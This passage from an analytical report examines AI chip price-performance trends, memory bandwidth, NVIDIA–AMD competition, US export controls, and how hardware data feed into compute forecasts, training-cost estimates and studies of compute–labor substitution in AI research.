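Other research also points to a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the lowest cost of FP32 speed was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, after falling tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century. Earlier studies that Epoch AI reviewed in 2022 fit this pattern, with several, including one by the economist William Nordhaus in 2001, putting the doubling time for computing in general at 1.6 or 1.7 years.

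Slower progress has a physical explanation. According to Baily and colleagues, until 2003 each new generation of chips cut the length and width of a transistor by about 30%, which halved its area. Smaller transistors also used less power, so a chip with twice as many produced about the same heat. Once doubling the transistors meant more heat, cooling became a constraint, and chip makers relied more on larger chips and specialized circuits. Commenters on the blog post also noted that transistors can't be smaller than atoms.

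Competition and cheaper manufacturing can lower prices even if chips stop getting faster, but the possible gain is limited. If NVIDIA gave up its entire gross margin of about 75%, its prices would fall by a factor of four, but only once. For a 1,000-fold improvement, the remaining factor of 250 would have to come from better chips or cheaper production.

The post's table of recent hardware also mixes number formats. For example, it lists the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity, but the RTX 4090's ordinary speed as if it were an 8-bit speed. A series that moves to shorter formats over time tends to curve upward even if the underlying technology improves steadily.

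Sales data since 2023 fit steady growth much better. A doubling time of 0.93 years or less would have raised performance per dollar nearly eightfold or more between early 2023 and late 2025, but Epoch AI's average rose 2.5-fold. The comparison is inexact because Kurzweil's chart follows the best value available, while Epoch AI's series follows the average purchase. The author is right that a trend in GPUs can't rule out a new technology that improves faster, but that is a reason for widening a forecast's range, not for centering it on a thousandfold gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even the GPU trends will continue at their past rates, since shorter number formats and multi-chip designs may soon bring smaller gains.

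### Has memory kept up?

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed, especially per dollar. The table shows doubling times in years.

| Chips | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2023), 47 AI chips | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Same study, GPUs in general | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 102 data-center GPUs | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Per dollar, 68 data-center GPUs | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Per dollar, fastest GPU of each year | 12.3 | 12.7 |

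The two studies' estimates for AI hardware differ less than they seem to. Epoch AI's 90% interval for bandwidth is three to five years, which includes Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate of 3.4 years. Their data also run two years longer than Epoch AI's and include the latest chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

HBM accounts for much of the progress in memory. On chips that use it, capacity grew by 31.8% a year and bandwidth by 26.8%, about 14 percentage points faster than on chips with ordinary graphics memory. But these chips also cost much more, so most of the advantage disappears per dollar. For all 68 GPUs with prices, capacity per dollar grew by 9.0% a year and bandwidth per dollar by 7.8%. Adjusting for inflation of 2.5% a year would raise these rates to about 12% and 10%.

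At the launch prices in Epoch AI's hardware database, the H100 offers 1.40 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as the A100 but 6% less memory bandwidth per dollar, because bandwidth roughly doubled while the price more than doubled. A dollar spent on H100s at launch would therefore have produced slightly fewer tokens per second than a dollar spent on A100s when running a language model for a single user.

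At Del Sozzo and colleagues' rates, 16-bit speed per dollar grows 31-fold in ten years, while bandwidth per dollar grows only 2.1-fold. A forecaster who applied the 16-bit rate to a task limited entirely by bandwidth would overstate the improvement by a factor of almost 15. The 16-bit rate is a better guide for training.

Few tasks have to depend on bandwidth that heavily. Storing a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data the chip must read by three-quarters, so a bandwidth-limited task runs up to four times as fast on the same hardware. If developers made that change over the same ten years, the 2.1-fold gain would become about 8.5-fold, or 24% a year. Serving many users at once also helps. Forecasting the cost of running AI models therefore requires assumptions about the number format and the number of simultaneous users, as well as a trend in hardware prices.

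## What can the data show about competition between chip makers?

Specifications show how close rival chips are in rated performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest data-center GPUs that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel released each year from 2017, ignoring price. In 2017, NVIDIA's V100 was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's MI25 because it had tensor cores and the MI25 had nothing similar. AMD added its own matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was slightly ahead of NVIDIA's.

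| 2025 comparison | NVIDIA B300 | AMD MI355X | AMD relative to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | | | 1.12× |
| FP32 speed, as published | 1,125 trillion FLOP/s | about 157 trillion FLOP/s | 0.14× |
| Memory | 270 GB | 288 GB | 1.07× |
| Maximum power | | | 1.27× |

Intel's Max 1550 roughly matched the H100 in FP16 in 2023, but Intel's 2024 card was a more general-purpose product and fell well behind.

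NVIDIA appears to have a 7.15-fold lead in FP32 only because its figure is for the less precise TF32 format. Its actual FP32 speed is 80 trillion FLOP/s, about half of AMD's. AMD is therefore probably ahead in FP32 too, though few AI developers need it.

### Why hasn't parity on paper brought parity in sales?

AMD's AI chips brought in just over $5 billion in 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips. Software, supply and the connections between chips probably explain much of the gap.

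Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of NVIDIA's success to CUDA, its programming platform. They judge CUDA to be ahead of AMD's ROCm and Intel's oneAPI in efficiency, adoption and third-party software support. A developer who switches to AMD has to adapt and retest existing code, so a 12% advantage in peak speed may not justify the switch. SemiAnalysis tested the MI300X in 2024 and also found that AMD's advantage in specifications didn't carry over to real workloads.

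Comparing single chips also leaves out how well the chips work together. NVIDIA has sold racks of 72 linked GPUs since late 2024. AMD presented its own rack-scale system, Helios, with the MI455X chip in July 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

Supply limits a chip maker's sales even when buyers want to switch to it. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was 5.3% of NVIDIA's in 2025. NVIDIA has also had shortages. It acknowledged giving chips first to the customers it thought would use them soonest, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nvidia Is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*. Regulators also asked whether customers who bought only from NVIDIA got better prices and earlier deliveries. If they did, some buyers may have avoided AMD's chips for fear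 that NVIDIA would delay their orders.

AMD may have closed more of the gap in 2026. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU, A 320 Billion Transistor Behemoth*, reports that the MI455X has a peak speed of 40,000 trillion FP4 operations a second and 432 GB of memory, which is 50% more than NVIDIA's Rubin has. In November, AMD reported that each MI455X in a Helios system produced 21,333 tokens a second running the language model DeepSeek-R1. That was up to 30% more than NVIDIA's latest published result for its Rubin rack, according to the Korean news report 박 (2026), *엔비디아 내홍 속 AMD 차세대 AI 칩 공세*. AMD ran the test and chose the model, but the result comes from a working system, so it is better evidence than peak speed.

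### How much do buyers spend on each maker's chips?

The table shows each group's share of spending, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates in 2025 dollars.

| Group in Epoch AI's table | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips listed by name | 79.3% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Google TPU v6e | – | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Other | 20.7% | 17.3% | 14.1% |
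| Total spending | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |

NVIDIA's share looks steady at about 80%, but its true share in 2023 was above 79% because the "Other" row includes the A800 and H800, two chips NVIDIA made for China. The table doesn't show how far above. The rest of the row is AMD, Huawei, Cambricon (another Chinese company) and every TPU except the v6e.

Quarterly spending on "Other" rose from $1.2 billion to $2.9 billion during the first three quarters of 2023, while the group's performance per dollar fell by 18%. In October 2023, the United States banned exports of NVIDIA's A800 and H800 chips to China. In the following quarter, spending on the group fell to $1.9 billion and its performance per dollar rose by 36%. These changes would be expected if the two chips, which offer less performance per dollar than TPUs, had made up a growing part of the group and then mostly left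 it. If so, NVIDIA's share has declined since 2023. The separate sales file lists each chip, so it can be used to calculate shares by maker.

In the last quarter of 2025, the named NVIDIA chips accounted for 80% of spending, but NVIDIA shipped 65.5% of the computing power. The computing figure comes from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which converts each chip's 8-bit speed into an equivalent number of H100s. By that measure, Google shipped about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. Much of the difference between spending shares and computing shares arises because Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their suppliers.

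Other published market shares vary even more. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, published by an anti-monopoly campaign group, puts NVIDIA's share at about 85%. 박 cites a market research firm's estimate that NVIDIA had 54.2% and AMD 10.0% of a $120 billion market in 2025 that includes many kinds of accelerator. That would put NVIDIA's sales at $65 billion, less than half of the $155 billion in Epoch AI's table. The 54.2% is hard to believe, because defining the market more broadly should not reduce NVIDIA's own sales.

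Buyers are concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that Google owned the most, mainly because of its TPUs. A buyer that can design its own chips has more bargaining power than a startup, so a single price per chip can't describe what both pay.

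### Three reasons for a high price

Suppose a database lists two chips with the same peak speed, and company A launched its chip at $30,000 while company B launched its at $15,000. These records would fit at least three different kinds of market.

| Explanation | Cost to make A's chip | Cost to make B's chip | Why buyers pay $30,000 for A's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | $25,000 | $10,000 | More memory and faster connections let it do twice as much useful work. |
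| Scarcity | $10,000 | $10,000 | The chips are equally useful, but B has sold out. A has 100,000 chips for 160,000 buyers, so it raises its price until 60,000 of them drop out. |
| Market power | $10,000 | $10,000 | The chips are equally useful and both are in stock, but A's customers would have to spend $15,000 per chip to move their software to B. |

B's chip offers twice as much speed per dollar in all three cases, so launch prices and speeds can't tell them apart.

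Cost data would help distinguish the quality case from the other two, because A earns $5,000 per chip in the quality case and $20,000 in the others. Prices and quantities over time would help separate scarcity from market power. Once A and B can make enough chips, the price falls toward $15,000 in the scarcity case but stays at $30,000 in the market power case. Real markets usually combine all three. NVIDIA's B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for several times that, so production cost can't explain most of its price. But high margins alone don't show whether the price reflects a shortage, customers' dependence on CUDA or the need to recover development costs.

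### What data does a model of competition need?

Modeling competition requires data on how many of each chip were sold, what buyers paid over the product's life, what it cost to make, and what buyers could have chosen instead. Of these, a hardware database has only the specifications of some alternatives.

Epoch AI's estimated unit counts for NVIDIA and AMD depend on assumed prices, so they are unsuitable for measuring how buyers respond to prices. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the unit count comes out 9% too low. A regression on such data would tend to show sales falling by about 1% for each 1% increase in price, regardless of how buyers behave.

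Real sales figures alone would not show how price affects demand. A chip with excellent software may sell well at a high price, so a simple regression could make high prices appear to increase sales. Economists usually look for something that changes the price without changing how much buyers want the chip, such as a rise in the cost of memory.

The way a product's price changes over time can be evidence of competition. In *Price Setting in an Innovative Market*, Copeland and Shapiro (2013) studied US store sales of personal computers from 2001 to 2009. A typical Windows PC was on sale for four months, during which its price fell by 12%, while the prices of Apple's computers hardly changed. Falling component costs can't explain the difference, since Apple used many of the same components. Copeland and Shapiro built a model in which companies keep overtaking one another with better computers,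 and it reproduced the falling prices. With only one company in the model, prices stayed flat even though the technology improved at the same rate.

Epoch AI's estimated price for the H100 fell by about 7% a year between 2023 and 2025, while PC prices in the study fell by 36% a year. The H100's slow decline looks more like that of Apple's prices, which could mean competition is weak, but a long shortage would also have kept the price high. The same comparison isn't possible for most other AI chips because Epoch AI gives only one price for each.

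List prices also don't show secret discounts or their effect on competitors. *The Dynamics of Technology Adoption and Vertical Restraints* (Eizenberg, Pechy and Sovinsky, 2017) describes how Intel gave computer makers rebates that depended on how much they bought from Intel and sometimes on how much they bought from AMD.

**Costs and alternatives.** Economists often use a simple rule to link a company's profit margin to its customers' alternatives:

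(price − cost of one more chip) / price = 1 / elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage of sales the company would lose if it raised its price by 1%. FitzGerald reports a gross margin of 73.4% for NVIDIA, which under this rule would imply an elasticity of about 1.4, meaning that few customers leave when prices rise. But the rule assumes that the company can make as many chips as it wants and that selling a chip today doesn't affect later demand, and neither assumption fits AI chips well.

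### Would Intel have innovated more without AMD?

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses the kinds of data that studies of AI chips lack. It models the market for desktop processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD together held about 95% of it. A research firm supplied figures for units sold, average selling prices and production costs. Benchmark scores measured quality, annual reports gave research spending, and household surveys showed which processors people already owned.

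They used each company's average selling price in each quarter, not launch prices, and converted prices and costs to 2000 dollars. They assumed each company sold only one product, because a model with full product ranges would have taken too long to solve.

In the model, a buyer compares a new processor with the old one at home:

value of buying = γ × log quality − α × price + brand preference + personal taste

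value of waiting = γ × log quality of the old processor + personal taste

Here γ measures how much buyers care about quality, and α measures how much they care about price. Buyers also think about the future, since a better or cheaper processor may arrive next quarter.

Each quarter, both companies choose a price and a research budget x. Research either raises quality by 20% or achieves nothing, and the chance of success is

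ax / (1 + ax)

where a is the company's research efficiency. It is higher for a company that is behind, because copying is easier than inventing. The solution is an equilibrium in which each company's plan is the best response to the other's and everyone's expectations about the future are correct.

Goettler and Gordon estimated seven parameters, including γ and α, by trying different sets of values. For each set, they solved the model and simulated the industry many times. They kept the values whose results came closest to 15 statistics from the real industry, such as average prices and the share of revenue spent on research. The fit is reasonable but not exact. Intel's average price was $220 in the data and $206 in the simulations, while AMD's was $100 in the data and $123 in the simulations.

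In an estimate especially relevant to NVIDIA and AMD, Goettler and Gordon calculate that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel processor than for an equally fast AMD one, which is almost as much as the average Intel processor cost. In their model, the premium has to be this large to explain why AMD's market share never rose above 22%, even when its processors were faster. They call it a brand effect, but it would also include anything else that kept buyers away from AMD, possibly including Intel's rebates.

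They then removed AMD from the model and solved it again.

| Simulated outcome | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $194 | $297 |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
| Chance that the best processor improves in a quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% |
| Industry profits | $408 billion | $567 billion |
| Consumer surplus | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion |

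Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. The last two rows are totals over a long simulated future, with later years counting less.

Without AMD, innovation would be 4.2% faster, but consumers would lose $121 billion, or about $12 billion a year, because prices would rise by half. Profits would rise by more than consumers lose, so the combined total for consumers and producers would be about 1% higher.

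Innovation is faster when Intel has no rival because processors don't wear out. Once most people own one, Intel can sell more only by making a new one that is clearly better, and without a rival it can charge more for the improvement. But if enough first-time buyers arrive each quarter, a monopolist has less need to persuade existing owners to upgrade, and innovation is faster with two companies than with one.

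The 4.2% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to AI chips. Spending on them grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, so most purchases added computing power rather than replacing old chips. In Goettler and Gordon's model, such fast growth favors competition.

The data also contain no period in which Intel had no rival, so the comparison with monopoly comes entirely from the model. A standard statistical test rejects that model as an exact description of the industry, and the result on innovation depends on its assumptions. *Essays on the Relationship Between Competition and Innovation* (Zhao, 2022) also models Intel and AMD, but lets companies save up improvements and choose when to release them. Here, removing AMD reduces research spending by 12.4% and slows quality improvement by 0.9%, the opposite of Goettler and Gordon's result. Consumers lose 4.7% of their surplus, close to the 4% loss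 in the earlier model. The harm to consumers is therefore better supported than either claim about innovation.

### Models of the graphics card market

*The Duopoly Analysis of Graphics Card Market* (Xi, 2020) models competition between NVIDIA and ATI, whose graphics business now belongs to AMD. The paper uses no sales, price or cost data and makes no estimates.

Xi assumes that making one more card costs nothing, on the grounds that production costs are less than a tenth of the price. The companies first sell identical cards and then use research to make them different. In the second stage, buyers with different tastes are spread evenly along a line of length L, with one company at each end. A buyer at distance x from a company loses cx² from getting a card that doesn't quite suit them, where c measures how much the mismatch matters. The buyer who is indifferent between companies A and B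 is at the point where

price of A + cx² = price of B + c(L − x)²

If each company chooses its most profitable price, both charge cL². Each sells to half the line, so each earns cL³/2. Xi concludes that companies can raise profits most effectively by using research to make their products more different, which increases L. But L is also the number of buyers, so part of the extra profit in the formula comes from a larger market rather than from more distinctive cards.

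Xi then describes research as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by investing, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither invested. The profits are made-up numbers: 50 each if both invest, 100 each if neither does, and 200 for a company that invests alone. The conclusion follows from these numbers, so it isn't evidence about NVIDIA and AMD. The model can still show why companies might want their products to differ. To estimate c for real graphics cards, a researcher would need data on how many buyers switch when one company changes its price.

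No one appears to have published an estimated model of NVIDIA and its rivals comparable to Goettler and Gordon's. Wilson's study of graphics cards and Ethereum uses real data, but it covers the resale market, not the makers' decisions. When Wilson extended the data from the summer of 2021 to December, the link between Ethereum and the RTX 3080's price weakened by about a third, and the link for the RTX 3060 Ti disappeared. Ethereum mining was due to end in 2022, so buyers may have expected to earn less from the cards. This is an example of a price changing with demand while the specifications and the maker's costs stay the same.

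### How have export rules shaped the records?

The H20 is one of several chips that NVIDIA designed to comply with US export rules. In October 2022, the first rule restricted sales to China of chips that had both a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and connections of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 exceeded the first limit and met the second. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which had slower connections but the same peak speed, and did much the same with the H800. A trend in peak speed would not show how these chips differ from the originals.

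Later rules closed this gap and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The A100's density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0. The main thresholds Del Sozzo and colleagues list for 2025 are:

| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
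| Less strict | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

NVIDIA's H20 falls just below the US export-control limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,370, only 1% under the 2,400 limit. Its area is about 814 mm², so its performance density (TPP divided by area) is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The H200, from the same generation, has 6.7 times the TPP, so NVIDIA could have made the H20 much faster.

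At about $12,000, the H20 offers 0.32 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the H100's 2025 price. Chinese buyers accepted this partly because they had few alternatives. This ratio also understates the H20's usefulness for some work. Export rules did not limit its memory bandwidth, which is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, higher than the H100's, so it can generate text for a single user at least as fast.

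The H20 accounted for 10% of the spending in Epoch AI's data in 2024, and leaving it out raises average performance per dollar in the third quarter from 1.03 to 1.12. Spending on it then fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third. The US government had begun to require a license for H20 exports in April, and a demand model that leaves out this rule would count the drop as a loss of interest among buyers.

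In December 2025, the United States agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved foreign customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this reduced the gap in TPP between the best chip available in the United States and the best exportable one from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold. Epoch AI's prices give a larger initial per-dollar gap, about 7.3-fold, mainly because its prices for NVIDIA's newest chips are lower. Because of the 25% fee, NVIDIA no longer keeps the full price a foreign buyer pays.

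A model of competition should probably treat China as a separate market, since buyers there have a different set of chips to choose from. This is difficult to do with sales records, because Chinese companies can also rent NVIDIA chips in other countries. 박 reports that the US government is considering limits on Chinese companies' use of data centers in places such as Malaysia. A chip sold to a Malaysian data center may serve Chinese customers, and neither the hardware database nor the sales estimates record who uses it.

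## How do forecasts and models of AI firms use these data?

A forecast of computing power usually contains a formula like this:

compute in t years = budget in t years × FLOP per dollar today × 2^(t/D)

Here D is the doubling time of price-performance. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report set D at 2.5 years, or 32% growth a year. The table compares this with two years, which roughly fits the long-run data for AI chips, and with 1.7 years, the pace in Epoch AI's sales data since 2023. For the growing budget, the table uses growth of 2.4× a year, which is how fast Cottier and colleagues found the cost of the largest training runs has risen since 2016.

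| Doubling time | Gain in 5 years, fixed budget | Gain in 5 years, growing budget | Years to 1,000× compute, fixed budget | Years to 1,000× compute, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 4.0× | 320× | 24.9 | 6.0 |
| 2.0 years | 5.7× | 450× | 19.9 | 5.7 |
| 1.7 years | 7.7× | 610× | 16.9 | 5.4 |

After five years, the fastest rate gives 1.9 times as much compute as the slowest. Growth in spending alone multiplies compute by about 80 in that time. The 90% interval for spending growth is 2.0× to 2.9× a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and 205-fold over five years. A better spending estimate would therefore improve a forecast more than a better doubling time.

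If compute per dollar doubles every 1.7 years instead of every 2.5, a fixed budget buys a thousand times more compute eight years sooner. If spending grows 2.4× a year, the thousandfold increase comes only about seven months sooner.

### How has Cotra's assumption held up?

Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time closely matches the 2022 estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, but it now looks slightly slow for AI chips. It implies a fourfold gain between 2020 and 2025, about 30% less than the 5.7-fold gain implied by a two-year doubling time.

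That error is small compared with the one for algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Over five years, effective compute would grow 3.7-fold at the expected rate and 243-fold at the actual rate. The retrospective also describes John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which updated Cotra's. When Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's newer ones, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

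*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected to Cotra's assumption of a 2.5-year hardware doubling time lasting 50 years, and expected slower progress. Hardware progress in the first few years doesn't support the objection, but so short a period hardly tests it. Cotra capped the total gain at roughly two-millionfold, which takes about 52 years at a steady 2.5-year doubling. If the doubling time were four years instead, hardware would improve about 6,000-fold in 50 years rather than a millionfold. The dispute matters a great deal to someone who expects advanced AI in 2060, but little to someone who expects it by 2030.

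Comparing such assumptions takes care because forecasters often predict slightly different quantities. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with predictions by people with good forecasting records. These forecasters predicted the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on any widely used processor. A cheap gaming card could set that price, whereas Cotra needed the cost of computation for training a large model.

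### Depreciation in training costs

Price-performance also sets the depreciation rate in Cottier and colleagues' estimates of training costs. They assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve. That rate, r, is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten), equivalent to growth of 38% a year in speed per dollar. A chip is then worth 72% of its purchase price after one year. The hardware cost of a training run is

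purchase price × 10^(−r × age) × (1 − 10^(−r × length of run))

where age is the time from when the chips became available until training starts, and both times are in years.

A higher r lowers the chips' value at the start of the run but increases the share of that value they lose during it. The next table shows the net effect on cost for a short run, relative to the cost at r = 0.14.

| Age of hardware | r = 0.10 | r = 0.18 |
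|---|---|---|
| New | −29% | +29% |
| 1 year | −22% | +17% |
| 2 years | −14% | +7% |
| 3 years | −6% | −2% |

Cottier and colleagues tested the same two rates on their own data. Average costs fell by 15% at a rate of 0.10 and rose by 10% at 0.18, about what the formula gives for hardware a little under two years old. At 0.3, which matches NVIDIA's claim of a thousandfold gain in a decade, costs rose by 30%. The growth rate of training costs barely changed in any of these tests, because changing r shifts the costs of old and new models by similar percentages.

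The tested range corresponds to growth in speed per dollar of 26% to 51% a year, which covers most current estimates. A bigger concern is that chips may not lose value as quickly as the formula assumes. The same paper lists the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a fall of 17%, while the formula implies a fall of 48%. The comparison isn't exact because a used chip sells for less than a new one, but in a shortage the formula probably overstates depreciation, and therefore the cost of a training run.

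The rate matters more in their estimates for Google's TPUs. One of their two methods starts from the production cost of an H100 and adjusts for each TPU's speed and release date. For the first TPU, released in 2015, the date adjustment is a factor of 10.7. The factor would be 5.4 if r were 0.10 and 21 if r were 0.18, so this method's estimate could halve or double.

### Can AI companies replace compute with researchers?

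Economists can also use hardware prices to study how AI companies choose between hiring researchers and running more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate how easily research labor and compute can substitute for each other. This affects how fast AI might improve once AI systems can do AI research themselves. If labor can replace compute, a large supply of automated researchers could speed up AI progress using existing chips; otherwise, the number of chips would limit how much they could contribute.

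Suppose a company has H employees at wage w and uses an amount K of research compute at price r per FLOP. (This r is a price, not the depreciation rate above.) Its research effort is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

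The regression follows from assuming that the company minimizes its costs:

1. At the lowest cost, an extra dollar of compute adds as much research as an extra dollar of labor. The ratio of their marginal products therefore equals the ratio of their prices, r/w.
2. For this formula, the ratio of marginal products is γ/(1−γ) × (K/H)^(−1/σ).
3. Setting the two equal and solving gives K/H = [γ/(1−γ) × w/r]^σ.
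4. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope σ:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(γ/(1−γ)) + σ ln(w/r)

#### The data

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They include 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the periods the paper lists for the four companies add up to only 25 years.

Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business data provider, and include staff who don't do research. The best wage data come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and Whitfill and Wu fill the gaps with job postings and salary websites. They calculate the price of compute from Epoch AI's data on GPU rental rates. They match each company to its cloud provider and to the chips it was probably using, such as A100s for OpenAI in 2022 and H100s in 2024, then divide each chip's hourly rent by the number of operations it can perform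 in an hour.

Whitfill and Wu's weakest variable is research compute, which they estimate as a third of the total training compute of each company's models for the year. The ratio comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, on OpenAI's spending in 2024, but they apply it to every company in every year.

#### Two opposite results

The regression estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 in simulations that allow for errors in the data. On this estimate, compute and labor are strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster than the relative price of compute fell.

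Whitfill and Wu then replace compute with the number of large experiments a company can run, because testing an idea for a bigger model may take a bigger experiment. They measure this number as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant. The price of one experiment is then proportional to r × training compute, and the regression gains a term:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln(training compute)

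The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labor perfect complements. The result changes because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Although the price of a FLOP fell each year, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages.

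The second estimate has a serious problem because it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which means the number of large experiments never changes. The left side of the equation becomes ln(training compute) minus ln(headcount) minus a constant, and training compute also appears on the right. The regression can therefore only measure how headcount varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

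The first estimate is uncertain too. Adding training compute to the regression changed σ, which should not happen if the simple formula is correct. With only the 16 observations from 2020 onward, σ falls to 1.49, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Standard errors that allow for correlation within each company are also unreliable with only four companies.

#### Which hardware errors matter?

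Whitfill and Wu convert all prices to 2023 dollars, but this doesn't change w/r, the ratio of wages to GPU rents, because any deflator multiplies wages and rents from the same year by the same number. If a company pays wages in yuan and the data list its GPU rents in dollars, the ratio depends on the exchange rate.

Many errors in the hardware data also cancel out because the regression gives each company its own constant, which absorbs any error that stays the same over time.

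| Error in the price of compute | Effect on σ |
|---|---|
| Every price is twice the true one | None |
| One company always pays 40% less than the listed rent | None |
| The data ignore tensor cores, so compute seems to get cheaper too slowly | Too high |
| Chips achieve a falling share of peak speed, so compute seems to get cheaper too quickly | Too low |
| Some years have the wrong chip, at random | Usually too close to zero |

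The third error could be large. Suppose that over ten years wages double, compute per employee rises 1,000-fold, and the data show compute getting 10 times cheaper. The ratio of wages to compute prices rises 20-fold, so σ is ln 1,000 / ln 20, or 2.3. If compute really got 50 times cheaper, σ is 1.5. If it got 500 times cheaper, σ is 1.0.

When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, their first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. This moves it below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. The second estimate hardly changes, at −0.13. Anyone using the first estimate should check which chip, number format and rental price each observation is based on.

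GPU rental prices are a poor guide to what DeepMind's compute costs, because Google makes its own TPUs. This affects 11 of the observations. DeepMind's constant in the regression corrects for the difference only if the ratio of rental price to true cost stayed the same for a decade.

#### A model with less weight on hardware

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) combine compute and labor for the whole field. They multiply annual US investment in computers by FLOP/s per dollar, add up the results over time and subtract depreciation. Nearly all the growth in this stock of computing power comes from falling prices. Their formula for AI research output is

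output = A × compute^0.2 × labor^0.8

where A is productivity. The exponents come from the share of R&D organizations' output that goes to payroll, about 80%. This form assumes that σ is exactly 1, so it can't help decide between Whitfill and Wu's results.

Because the exponent is small, errors in the hardware data matter less. If compute doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output grows 7.2% a year and doubles in ten years. If compute doubles every 2.5 years instead, output grows 5.7% a year.

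Douglas and Verstyuk's assumption that AI research uses a constant share of all computing power is probably a larger source of error. They note that NVIDIA's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

### Subtracting hardware from AI progress

Running an AI model can get cheaper because of better software, better hardware or lower profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues try to separate these causes. They use models with downloadable parameters to limit the effect of margins, since any company can offer such a model and competition should keep its price close to cost. Then they divide the fall in cost by the gain in hardware price-performance to estimate the gain from software, so any error in the hardware figure carries over to the software figure. The table applies several hardware rates from earlier sections to the 4.6-fold annual fall in the cost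 of achieving a given score on GPQA-Diamond.

| Hardware measure | Hardware gain per year | Software gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, long-run | 1.08× | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 1.30× | 3.5× |
| 16-bit speed per dollar, long-run | 1.41× | 3.3× |
| All chips sold, after mid-2024 | about 2× | 2.3× |

Cloud companies were still using many older chips from April 2024 to November 2025, the period the model prices cover, so their average costs probably fell more slowly than the price-performance of new purchases improved. The last row may therefore overstate the fall in their costs, even though it best matches that period. The first row suits text generation for a single user. For a typical provider serving many users at once, the right figure is likely between the first and last rows.

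Number formats make the division between hardware and software gains less clear. If a provider switches a model from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, the chip does more work per second, but only because someone found a way to keep the model accurate. The whole gain counts as software if the hardware trend is measured in 16-bit performance, but most of it counts as hardware if the trend uses the shortest format.

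The remainder also includes everything else that affects prices. Dividing the 1.2-fold annual fall for all downloadable models by 1.30 gives 0.93, which would mean that software had become less efficient. More likely, many developers had goals other than a cheap GPQA-Diamond score, such as faster responses.

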